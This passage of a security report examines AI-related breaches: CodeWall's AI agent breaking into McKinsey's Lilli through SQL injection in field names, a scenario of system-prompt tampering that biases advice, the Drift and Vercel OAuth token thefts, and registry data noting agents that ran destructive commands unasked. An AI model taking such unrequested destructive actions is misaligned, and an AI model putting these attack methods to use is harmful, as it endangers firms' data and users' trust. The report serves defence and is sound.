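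Office365ITPros notes that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder should have been an obvious part of testing the label rule. It also calls on Microsoft to publish a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always existed or was introduced by a later change. If the error was there from the start, a thorough test at launch would have protected customers. If an update introduced it, customers need to test again after every update, and they do not control when updates arrive.

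## McKinsey: the security flaw in its company-wide assistant Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built its assistant, Lilli, in-house and could therefore fix a flaw itself, while Copilot's customers had to wait for their vendor. In March 2026, the security startup CodeWall reported that its software had broken into Lilli's database from the internet without a password. The flaw was a programming mistake that could occur in any web application, unlike EchoLeak, which depended on a language model following instructions in an email. The mistake was more serious in Lilli because the database also held the assistant's instructions.

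### What Lilli holds

McKinsey opened Lilli to the whole firm in July 2023 and later reported that 72 percent of staff were active on it and submitted more than 500,000 prompts a month. Lilli searches decades of internal research. Jacky Wright, then the firm's technology chief, described the process to The Stack in early 2025. Lilli looks for relevant passages by meaning and keyword, a separate model ranks them, and a filter built by McKinsey picks the best. Lilli then writes an answer that cites the underlying documents.

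Staff could also use ChatGPT, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lilli was the only tool they were allowed to enter confidential client data into. Such a rule helps prevent leaks like the one at Samsung. It also concentrates the firm's most sensitive questions in one system, so that system needs better protection than an ordinary internal website.

### A missing login and an unchecked field name

According to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall gave an AI agent a domain name and no credentials. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts commands from other programs. Of these, 22 required no login. One of them saved users' searches in the database and was vulnerable to SQL injection, an old attack on web forms.

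Lilli's developers had used the standard defense, parameterised queries, but only for part of each request. A toy example shows why that is not enough. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. The browser sends a field name and a value, `{"author": "Austen"}`, in a common format called JSON. The website's program turns them into this query:

```sql
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
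```

The question mark is the slot for "Austen", so a database command typed in its place does no harm. But the program copied the word "author" from the visitor's request straight into the query. A visitor who changes the field name to `1 = 1 OR author` gets a different query:

```sql
SELECT title FROM books WHERE 1 = 1 OR author = ?
```

Since 1 always equals 1, every book meets the condition, and the database returns the whole catalogue. The slot still protects the value, but the visitor did not need to tamper with it.

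A slot cannot hold a field name, because the name is part of the query's structure. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo cites guidance on this from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes web security advice. The usual remedy is a fixed list of allowed names, so the library's program would accept only "title", "author" and "year".

Lilli's database repeated the field names word for word in its error messages, which showed the agent that the names had reached the query. The agent sent 15 rounds of altered requests, learning more about the query from each error, until real data came back. It also found that Lilli returned some records to anyone who supplied the right identifier, without checking whether that person was allowed to see them. CodeWall reports that the agent combined the two flaws to read individual employees' search histories.

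CodeWall says the whole break-in took two hours, and its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that it cost $20 in tokens. CodeWall has not published the requests, so outsiders cannot reproduce the attack. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026), security analyst Edward Kiledjian judges the flaw credible but is less sure of the two hours, because this kind of extraction is usually slow.

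### How much the agent saw

CodeWall's figures are large, but most of them describe what the agent could have reached.

| Data | CodeWall's figure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | How many the agent read and how many it only counted |
| Files | 728,000 | Whether it could open them, or saw only names and download addresses |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Why the number exceeds the firm's roughly 43,000 employees |
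| Passages from internal research | 3.68 million | Whether it copied any |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95 | Whether it tested that it could change one |

The extra accounts probably belong to former employees, as a commenter suggested in *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the Hacker News discussion of the post. Later coverage, including DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026), reported the 95 configurations as 95 system prompts.

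McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data.

Both accounts could be true. Kiledjian points out that CodeWall doesn't clearly distinguish between the data an attacker could reach, the data the agent accessed and the data it took away. A query can return the number of rows in a table, such as 46.5 million, without returning any of the rows. McKinsey's denial covers only client data, so it could still be true if the agent read employees' search histories, provided those searches revealed nothing confidential about a client.

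McKinsey did not say in its statement where it kept the files. CodeWall found storage paths in the database, which suggests that the documents were stored separately. Separate storage would have protected them only if it required its own login. CodeWall mentions direct download addresses but does not explain whether they worked.

The finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs behind it, and McKinsey has not disclosed how far back they go. It is also unclear how long the database was open to outsiders. Lilli had been running for more than two years, but an anonymous Hacker News commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that at least a year earlier, employees could reach it only through the company's private network. If that is correct, the database was exposed for only part of the time Lilli had been running.

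The AI Incident Database classifies the case as an incident (*Incident 1412*) because CodeWall reported actual access to a live system. That is reasonable, but the public record shows no consequences for any client or employee, so the case is closer to a demonstrated flaw than to realized harm.

### Dates, permission and CodeWall's interest

The agent found the flaw on Saturday, February 28, 2026. CodeWall emailed McKinsey the next day. On Monday, March 2, McKinsey's security chief replied, and the firm closed the unprotected endpoints and blocked public access to the documentation. McKinsey's claim that it fixed the problem "within hours" fits this timeline if counted from Monday, when its staff confirmed the flaw. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the fix took a day, counting from the email. CodeWall published its post on March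 9, and McKinsey issued its statement on March 11.

McKinsey runs a vulnerability disclosure program on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. According to DHInsights, the program invites outsiders to probe designated systems and lets them publish their findings once McKinsey has fixed the flaw. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered following the program's policy to be explicit authorization. He also asked McKinsey for safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action. Nobody has confirmed that Lilli's live database was among the designated systems, so the program doesn't prove that McKinsey had agreed to this test.

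Price added that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the post before agreeing to a publication date. If so, they had a chance to object to the figures, which makes large errors less likely. But McKinsey did not address Price's claim in its statement.

CodeWall sells automated security testing, so it had a commercial reason to make the break-in sound dramatic, and its post ends with an invitation to customers. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* reports that the company formally launched in October 2026 with $4 million in new funding. The McKinsey break-in was one of its demonstrations. Price wrote on Hacker News that a language model had produced most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. The post presents McKinsey as the agent's own suggestion, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organizations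 with public disclosure policies.

CodeWall then tested McKinsey's two main rivals. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes public documentation for 372 endpoints at Boston Consulting Group, one of which ran database queries without requiring a login. In *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, CodeWall's agent found a working password in code that Bain's website sent to every visitor, and then found another SQL injection flaw.

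BCG and Bain both repaired the flaws. Rankiteo's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* relays BCG's position that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymized, public data, although CodeWall had reported the names of 399 BCG employees matched to the client cases they worked on. Bain disputed CodeWall's account of the scope and said the platform held no proprietary data.

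In all three cases the flaw was real, but its reach was uncertain. CodeWall's success in all three suggests that the leading consulting firms had similar weaknesses. It is weak evidence about other companies, because CodeWall chose each rival expecting to find the same mistakes there.

### How one edit could change a whole firm's advice

Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions from its developers, determined how it answered, which sources it cited and what it refused to do. CodeWall reports that these prompts were in the database it had entered, and that the injection allowed it to write to the database as well as read it.

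Suppose a consultant asks Lilli to help value a company that a client wants to buy. The answer depends on the discount rate, which is the annual return an investor demands. A business that pays its owner $10 million a year indefinitely is worth $100 million at a rate of 10 percent and $125 million at 8 percent. An attacker working for the seller could add a line to the system prompt telling Lilli to use 8 percent for companies in that industry. The consultant might not question the rate because it looks normal, and Lilli would also overvalue similar companies for every colleague who asked.

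Developers normally change how software behaves through a release, in which a colleague reviews the code, automated tests run and the system records who changed what. A prompt stored in a database can be changed without any of these steps. Companies often store prompts this way so that staff can fix a bad answer in minutes, but anyone who can write to the database can also skip the release process.

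CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since many databases can record every change and some companies keep old versions of their settings. McKinsey has not disclosed whether it did either. CodeWall also warns that an altered prompt could make Lilli include confidential information in its answers, but an attacker who could write to the database through this flaw could already read that information. Changing the advice Lilli gives adds more danger, because the harm continues for as long as consultants rely on the altered prompt, even after McKinsey has fixed the flaw.

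Consultants would have caught some bad advice by checking Lilli's citations or redoing the arithmetic. But the attacker could also have changed how Lilli cited its sources, and a slight bias in its advice is harder to notice than a plain error.

### Encouragement without a known mandate

McKinsey's leaders promoted Lilli energetically. Erik Roth, the senior partner who leads its development, said on McKinsey's podcast that the first question in every team meeting is "Have you asked Lilli?" New employees learn to use it, and reminders about it appear in the quarterly risk and legal assessments that everyone at the firm must complete. *McKinsey AI chatbot hacked to potentially access thousands of files* reports that OpenAI gave the firm a trophy for using 100 billion tokens.

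None of this is an adoption mandate. Roth described the meeting question as a way for leaders to set an example and admitted that the answer is often no. The quarterly assessments require employees to learn how to use Lilli safely, but do not require them to use it. High usage does not show that there was a mandate either, since people also use a tool heavily when it saves them time.

The closest evidence of a usage target is a McKinsey quote from Rodney Zemmel, who led the firm's AI transformation, saying that the firm approached it "with clear targets". He did not specify the targets, which could just as easily have concerned time saved or features delivered as staff usage, so the available evidence does not link the flaw to a mandate.

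An endpoint without a login is a developer's mistake, so a target for consultants would not explain it either. The developers could have been under pressure, but the evidence is poor. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) groups Lilli with "rushed or misconfigured" deployments without showing that anybody hurried. The anonymous commenter on Hacker News guessed that a senior partner had pushed to make Lilli reachable from the internet, but called their knowledge very outdated. Roth describes a slow rollout that began with about 2,500 colleagues and added others in waves. He was explaining how the team learned from users, though, so the slow pace is not evidence of careful security testing.

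### Which checks apply

A reviewer could have sent a request without logging in to each of the 200 or so endpoints in McKinsey's documentation and listed those that answered. This check would have found 22 endpoints, each of which would have needed a reason to be public. A short script can do this in minutes and repeat it after every update. McKinsey could also have set its servers to refuse every request without a login unless somebody had approved an exception. An endpoint mistakenly built without a login check would then have been blocked rather than exposed. Either measure would have stopped CodeWall's agent from getting in this way, although an employee with a login could still have exploited the injection.

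If the anonymous commenter is right that Lilli was once available only on the private network, the inventory mattered most when Lilli became reachable from outside. A missing login is a smaller risk when only employees can reach the endpoint.

**A penetration test that covers field names.** A penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems, should have found endpoints that accept requests without a login. But Price told The Stack that outside testers and McKinsey's own tools had missed the flaw for more than two years. I would treat his claim with some caution because he sells a competing service, and the testers may have examined an earlier version or only part of Lilli. He also said that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, had missed the injection when CodeWall tried it. Kiledjian explains that most tools change the values in a request but not the field names.

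A reviewer therefore needed to do more than order another standard test, either by asking the testers to alter field names too or by searching the code for places where text from a request becomes part of a query. D'Angelo recommends the same search for sort settings, which programs often insert into queries in the same way. At $20 per attempt, a company can also afford to run an AI agent against its own system after each significant change.

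The faulty endpoint only had to save searches. If CodeWall is right, the database account behind it had excessive permissions, because it could also read chats and edit prompts. McKinsey could have limited that account to adding rows to the search history. The injection would still have worked, but it could not have returned a chat or changed a prompt.

Prompts are safer still when they are stored with the program's code, so that every change goes through review and a release. A company that wants quicker edits can keep them in a separate database with its own login and record each change in a log that the application cannot alter. Wharton also recommends integrity checks and a way to restore earlier versions. For example, software could compare the live prompts with the approved ones every five minutes and raise an alarm if they differ. A reviewer can test these controls on a copy of the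 system by trying to change one word of a prompt from the search function's database account. The attempt should fail, and if it succeeds, somebody should receive an alert.

McKinsey would have exposed far fewer messages if it had deleted old chats. Lilli had been open to the whole firm for about 31 months when the agent got in, so the 46.5 million messages average 1.5 million a month. Lilli received 500,000 or more prompts a month, each with a reply, so McKinsey seems to have deleted little or nothing. If it had deleted chats after 90 days, about 4.5 million messages would have remained at that average rate, or roughly a tenth of the total. The actual number would have been somewhat higher because usage was growing.

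The questions people ask an AI assistant can be as confidential as documents. On Bain's platform, CodeWall reports finding 9,989 AI conversations, including some in which a client's employees asked how many customers a rival had lost. Wharton compares Lilli with Sears Home Services, where a researcher found 3.7 million chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings in databases without a password. Some recordings continued after the call ended and captured noise from customers' homes, which Sears had no evident reason to keep.

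Deleting chats has drawbacks, because consultants may want to reread a conversation from last year and a firm may have a legal duty to preserve some records. The firm can move those records to an archive that the assistant cannot reach. If it encrypts chats instead of deleting them, encrypting only the database's disks is not enough, because the database will decrypt the chats for any query it accepts, including an injected one. The application has to encrypt each message before storing it and keep the key outside the database, which makes old chats harder to search.

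## Salesloft Drift and Vercel: stolen access tokens from AI products

CodeWall's agent got into Lilli through a mistake in McKinsey's own code. A company with sound code can still lose data if attackers break into the maker of an AI product and steal the access tokens that users gave the product. In August 2025, attackers used tokens from Drift, a website chatbot, to copy customer records from many companies. In spring 2026, attackers used a token from Context.ai, which made AI agents for office work, to get into the web hosting company Vercel.

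### How consent becomes a token

The purchasing manager used OAuth when she clicked "allow" to connect her assistant to the customer database. OAuth is a standard for giving an outside application limited access (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2021), a draft from the body that maintains internet standards, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch photos from her account on a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends her browser to a login page that the photo site trusts. She enters her password and, if she has set one up, a second factor such as a code from her phone. The page then lists the access the printing service has requested, and the service gets its token once she agrees.

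Each item on that list is a scope, a named permission such as "view photos" or "delete photos". The token carries only the scopes she approved, which limits a thief as well as the printing service. Somebody who steals a "view photos" token can copy her pictures but cannot delete them or read her email.

Access tokens usually expire, often after about an hour. The printing service may also receive a refresh token, which can last for months and which it exchanges for new access tokens so that she doesn't have to keep logging in. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context.ai incident means for you* that Google issues both kinds and the app stores them on its servers. A vendor's server generally has to present the app's secret key to use a refresh token, but the vendor stores that key too, so an intruder may find the tokens and the key together.

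A stolen token works without a password or second factor because the login page checked those only once, when the user gave consent. After that, the photo site checks only the token. Jones and Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (2012) calls this common type of token a bearer token. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that these tokens survive password changes and that companies rarely audit them. An employee who resets her password after a security scare may therefore not cut off a thief's access.

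### The Drift theft

Drift is a chatbot that appears as a small icon in the corner of a company's homepage, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025). Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought Drift in 2024. The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub* reports that customers typically connect the chatbot to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection requires an access token, and Drift stored the tokens for all its customers.

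Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used these tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. The attacker counted the records of each type, such as customer accounts and support cases, downloaded them and searched the downloads for credentials, including passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Long-term AWS keys are easy to search for because their identifiers contain the letters AKIA. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials, which could give access to further systems.

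Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. Salesforce referred to a small number of its customers, which is consistent with Google's figure because Salesforce has so many. Later accounts often drop the word "potentially". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) states that attackers compromised the business applications of more than 700 organizations. The number that lost data may be lower, since stolen tokens did not always work. Okta, which sells login and identity software, was a Drift customer, and its token failed when the attacker tried it.

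The attacker had taken the tokens from Salesloft's own systems. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated jobs, and used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for stored secrets. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub. Mandiant's final summary dates the first activity to March 22 but does not identify the original point of entry, which is still not public.

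Salesloft first told customers they were safe if they had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

Cloudflare (2025), a web security and delivery company, published a minute-by-minute account of the breach of its Salesforce system. The attacker first logged in on August 12. Over the next two days they examined how Cloudflare's support staff handled cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. On August 17 they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and 24 seconds later they deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

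Cloudflare does not ask customers for passwords or keys in support cases, but customers often paste in whatever seems relevant. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a customer's programs control its Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. It also found that the attacker had tested a Cloudflare customer's token on August 9, three days before first entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system. That token was invalid and may have come from an earlier victim's records. If so, the attacker was already testing stolen credentials while still collecting more.

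The breach caused actual harm, since hundreds of companies probably had customer records stolen and had to replace credentials. In their accounts, Google, Salesloft and Cloudflare do not identify a later break-in that used those credentials.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications.

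The Vercel breach probably began with a malware infection at Context.ai. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Lumma Stealer, which copies saved passwords and login data, infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheat scripts for the online game Roblox. Hudson Rock calls this the likely origin because it was the only infection at Context.ai in its database and came a month before the intrusion. Hudson Rock sells this kind of data, and it argues that acting on it promptly would have prevented the whole attack. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, although Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), published on April 19, does not mention malware.

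According to that statement, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the product's servers would not have cancelled those tokens, because Google had issued them and would accept them until they expired or somebody revoked them.

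One token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then reached Vercel's internal systems. Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker may have used single sign-on, which lets one login open several services, or passwords found in the employee's email and files.

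Inside Vercel, the attacker read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosting company passes to a customer's program when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys for payment services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read its value back, but this was optional. Anyone with enough internal access could read the variables that customers hadn't marked.

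Vercel's bulletin says the attacker decrypted the stolen values, and Trend Micro quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying it encrypts all variables in storage. Encryption did not protect the values because Vercel's systems would decrypt a non-sensitive variable for an account with access to it. Some coverage, including Forrester's *Game Over For Trust*, describes the values as unencrypted.

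Vercel says the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers, plus a few accounts it found later, but has not said how many. Even a small number could matter, because each customer's variables may give access to several other services. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects may keep 500 to 1,500 in one place.

One customer's report suggests that a stolen key was circulating before Vercel warned anyone. He said that OpenAI notified him on April 10, nine days before Vercel's bulletin, about a leaked key that he had stored only on Vercel. His report does not show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* quotes Rauch as saying that the attacker was active beyond Context.ai, distributing malware to find keys to Vercel and other providers. Vercel also found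 some compromised accounts that it considers unrelated to its own breach, so some stolen keys may not have come through Context.ai.

### An approved chatbot and an employee's sign-up

| | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Who connected the product | Companies that used it on their websites | At least one employee, with a work account |
| Probable way in | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's AWS environment | An infected computer, then Context.ai's AWS environment |
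| What the tokens opened | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | An employee's Google Workspace account, which led to Vercel's systems |
| Possible victims | More than 700 organizations | An undisclosed number of Vercel's customers |
| What the attacker looked for | Credentials in customer records | Credentials in environment variables |

Cloudflare chose Drift for its website and accepted responsibility for that choice. A reviewer in 2024 would probably have approved Drift because it was a popular product from an established company. The approval did not protect Cloudflare, which fits the BlackFog survey finding that most organizations with an AI-related incident traced it to an approved tool.

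The Context.ai connection apparently bypassed procurement. Context.ai says Vercel was not a customer, and Vercel describes the product only as a tool that an employee used. Neither says whether a manager knew about it. Both companies have an interest in how readers divide the blame. Context.ai stresses that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed such broad consent, and Vercel stresses that the attack began at Context.ai, but both could be true.

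Vercel might have avoided the breach if it had bought Context.ai's product for companies. That version runs on the customer's own systems, and Context.ai says the breach did not affect it, so the Vercel employee's token might never have been on the server that the attacker entered. A contract would also have given Context.ai a contact person to warn at Vercel. But in March Context.ai had not yet realized that the tokens had been stolen, so a contract alone would not have brought Vercel an earlier warning.

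### Did the language model matter?

Arcade's *Vercel ContextAI and the OAuth hoarding problem* argues that the Vercel breach followed a decades-old pattern, in which an outside application stores long-lived tokens with broad access and becomes a valuable target. On this view, the Salesloft Drift and Vercel cases are both ordinary vendor breaches at companies that happened to sell AI. Neither attacker used prompt injection or needed to interact with a model.

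The argument is convincing for Drift. If a company replaced the chatbot with a plain contact form that saved each inquiry to Salesforce, the form's maker would need a similar token, and a thief could use it in the same way. A very similar attack happened two months later. Okta reports that from late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and used them to enter Salesforce systems. Okta's figures suggest that this put more than 200 organizations at risk, and its account does not involve a language model.

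Context.ai's product gives more support to the opposing view that AI products ask for unusually broad access. An ordinary slide-making program may need permission only to save a file, but an agent asked to "prepare me for tomorrow's client meeting" may need the calendar, the mailbox and the file store. Its developer can't know in advance which of these a user's next request will involve, so the easy solution is to ask for everything at sign-up. According to Agarwal, the Vercel employee granted all the Google Workspace permissions that the product requested.

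Developers don't have to design agents this way. The product could have requested calendar access when a user's task first required it, and mailbox access only if another task did. Some older products, such as mail programs and backup services, also need broad access. None of these accounts compares the scopes requested by AI products with those requested by other products, so the claim that AI products request more is plausible but unmeasured. Arcade sells technology for controlling what agents can access, so it also benefits if readers see stored tokens as the main problem.

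The model therefore made no difference to how either attacker got in, though in the Vercel case the product's use of agents may have made the stolen token more powerful. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have also been collecting access tokens for AI services for "LLM-jacking", in which they run models on somebody else's account.

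### No known mandate in either case

The Drift theft shows no link to an AI mandate. Salesloft and Google do not mention a target for AI use, and Cloudflare says it used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors contact it. A target for employees' AI use would also not explain how someone got into Salesloft's GitHub account.

Vercel's bulletin and Context.ai's statement also don't mention any pressure, such as a usage target, that could have led the employee to connect an unnecessary agent. Forrester blames companies for adopting online software faster than they learned to secure it. That may be true of Vercel, but it is a comment about the industry and doesn't show why this employee connected the agent.

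### Approving consents and limiting scopes

Requiring an administrator to approve new applications would have been the most direct protection for Vercel. When the employee clicked "allow", the request would have been held for review. The reviewer would have seen a little-known product requesting access to everything in a work account, and could have refused it, asked for narrower scopes or suggested the company version. Trend Micro recommends treating every such consent as the approval of a new vendor. A reviewer can test the setting by trying to connect a harmless, unapproved app from an ordinary employee's account. The attempt should fail.

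Employees who wait two weeks for approval of a useful tool may connect it to a personal account and copy work files there. A company can reduce the number of requests that need human review by automatically allowing apps that ask only for a name and email address, and having a person review those that ask for access to mail or files. This review would not have prevented the Drift theft, since the victims wanted the connection.

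For Drift, it was more useful to ask what data the chatbot needed to read. The security company Sophos used the chatbot without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which it says greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data (*Salesloft Drift security incident*, 2025). Other companies needed the connection to pass inquiries to their sales staff, but a chatbot that records new inquiries may not need to read years of support cases like those stolen from Cloudflare. A reviewer can check this before launch by logging in with the integration's permissions and trying to open a support case. If the case opens and no chatbot feature needs that access, the company should remove the permission. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each integration the least access it needs and never to use administrator accounts for vendors.

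### Expiry dates and tokens that work in only one place

Larsen and colleagues advise companies to set session time limits in Salesforce, and Cloudflare began replacing the secrets behind its integrations weekly. Doing this earlier could have helped, since Cloudflare's timeline shows about 4.5 days between the attacker's first login and the main export. If Cloudflare had already been replacing the secret weekly, on a schedule unrelated to the attack, the chance of a replacement in that gap would have been about 4.5 out of 7, or 65 percent.

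That estimate is optimistic. The attacker had already taken some case data on August 13, and would probably have hurried if tokens expired quickly. Drift also needed the new secret in order to keep working. Mandiant dates the last suspicious activity in the intrusion to September 5, so an attacker who still had access to Drift's systems in August might have copied the new secret. Expiry is more useful against old, forgotten tokens, such as one from an app an employee tried once.

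Okta's experience is the best evidence that limiting where a token works would have been more effective. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attacker tried to use a valid Drift token to access Okta's Salesforce system. Salesforce refused the request because it came from an IP address that was not on Okta's list. Drift had published the addresses its servers used, so other customers could have made the same list before August. A reviewer can test the restriction by using a valid test token from an unlisted address.

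Okta says that many vendors still do not offer this setting. Another option is to bind the token to a cryptographic key held by the application, so that the token is useless without the key. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth lists these sender-constrained tokens as a defense against the misuse of stolen tokens. Okta sells products that support them. Both defenses are weaker when the attacker controls the vendor's servers, as in the Drift theft, because the attacker may be able to send requests from an approved address or use the key where it is stored. But the attacker would have to stay inside the vendor's network to use the tokens, which gives the vendor more opportunity to notice the intrusion.

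### An inventory of tokens

A company can revoke only the tokens it knows about, so it needs an inventory of connected apps that records each app's owner, scopes, date of consent and date of last use. Google Workspace administrators can get much of this from the console page that lists outside apps with access. Hudson Rock describes how to search that page for Context.ai's app, which takes about a minute. If someone at Vercel had checked the page in January 2026 for apps with broad scopes and no business owner, Context.ai's product would have been a good candidate for removal, provided the employee had connected it by then.

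Companies should also use the inventory to remove integrations they no longer use. Sophos reports that Secureworks retired Drift and all associated integrations in April 2025, four months before the theft. If a company stops using a chatbot but leaves its Salesforce token active, an attacker can still steal the token and use it.

### Secrets in customer records

Both attackers were looking for credentials, so companies can limit the damage from such thefts by keeping credentials out of places that many people and programs can read. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote software to search its support cases for its own tokens. It could have run the same search every night beforehand and cancelled any token it found. Larsen and colleagues recommend searching text for secrets with Trufflehog, a free program that Cloudflare's attacker also used.

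Removing a secret as it arrives is better still. When a customer pastes a key into a support form, software can recognize the pattern, leave the key out of the saved case and warn the customer to replace it. A reviewer can test this by submitting a case with a fake AWS key and searching Salesforce for it. Pattern matching finds keys with a fixed format but misses a sentence like "the password is the name of our street", so support staff still need to watch for secrets.

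Vercel's customers could have protected their keys by marking them as sensitive, but a safer default works better than relying on developers to remember a setting. Blockport's *Stolen OAuth token widens Vercel breach* reports that Vercel now marks new variables as sensitive by default. Customers still have to replace any values the attacker had already read. Vercel also warns that deleting a project is not enough, because a stolen database password keeps working until someone changes it on the database.

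### Rehearsing revocation

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, 2025, but Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until August 23. It disabled its Drift account and removed Salesloft's software on August 25. The delay probably did Cloudflare little harm, since the attacker had finished on August 17.

Revoking access also took several steps. Google reported on August 28 that it had revoked the Drift Email tokens, eight days after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce ones. Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the app's own keys, but customers who had connected other products with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves. A company that followed only the first notice could have left several connections open.

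A rehearsal would reveal such gaps. The security team picks a vendor, assumes an attacker has all its tokens, and times how long it takes to find and revoke each one. It then tries a revoked token from a test account to make sure the service refuses it. The team should also note what stops working, because a manager who doesn't know whether revocation will shut down the sales department may hesitate during a real attack. When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, sales teams could no longer update customer records through it, and their forecasts became unavailable or out of date.

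## What incident registries and controlled replications show about causes

Individual cases cannot show which causes are common, because companies and journalists decide which failures become public. In 2026, one research team collected 487 incidents in a registry, and another rebuilt 96 incidents as simulations to test whether the reported cause produces the harm. Neither team recorded adoption mandates, but their results help weigh other explanations, such as attackers, excessive permissions and ordinary mistakes.

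### What a registry can count

Kumar and colleagues published the Agent Incident Registry in September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports, court records and older incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They included an event only if they could open a source and quote a passage that established it, and they set aside 52 leads that failed this test. The test confirms that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong.

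The registry separates events by how they became public, which turns out to predict almost perfectly whether anyone suffered harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat that came out through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

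Of the 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involve realized harm. This share depends on what gets published. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 31 percent without making anybody safer. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that an agent will harm someone, or the share of agent failures that do harm. A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents completed, and nobody has one. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate failure rates, rank vendors or judge which controls work. The sources for 390 of the records contain no information on how any control performed.

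Raw shares of realized harm can be misleading about the effect of autonomy because they depend on the mix of disclosure types. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 8 percent of those about simple assistants involve realized harm, compared with 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalog so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42 percent for assistants and 45 percent for fully autonomous agents. The adjustment relies on some very small groups, so it does not prove that autonomy is harmless.

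The paper's breakdown implies that 44 of the 92 failures without an adversary involved physical machines run by other kinds of AI. In another 38, a generative AI agent acted on its own mistake, for example by running a destructive command or publishing something without being asked, and 34 of these caused actual harm. These cases are numerous enough to matter for testing. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's security tests for agents include an attacker, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a database by accident. The registry's creators work for a company that sells security products for agents, but this finding gives little support to products that only look for attacks.

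### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

A registry records what people blamed for a failure but doesn't test whether they were right. Wang and colleagues test such explanations with ROGUE-AI, the system used for the simulations of unapproved wiki edits. Their main example is a deletion on Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent.

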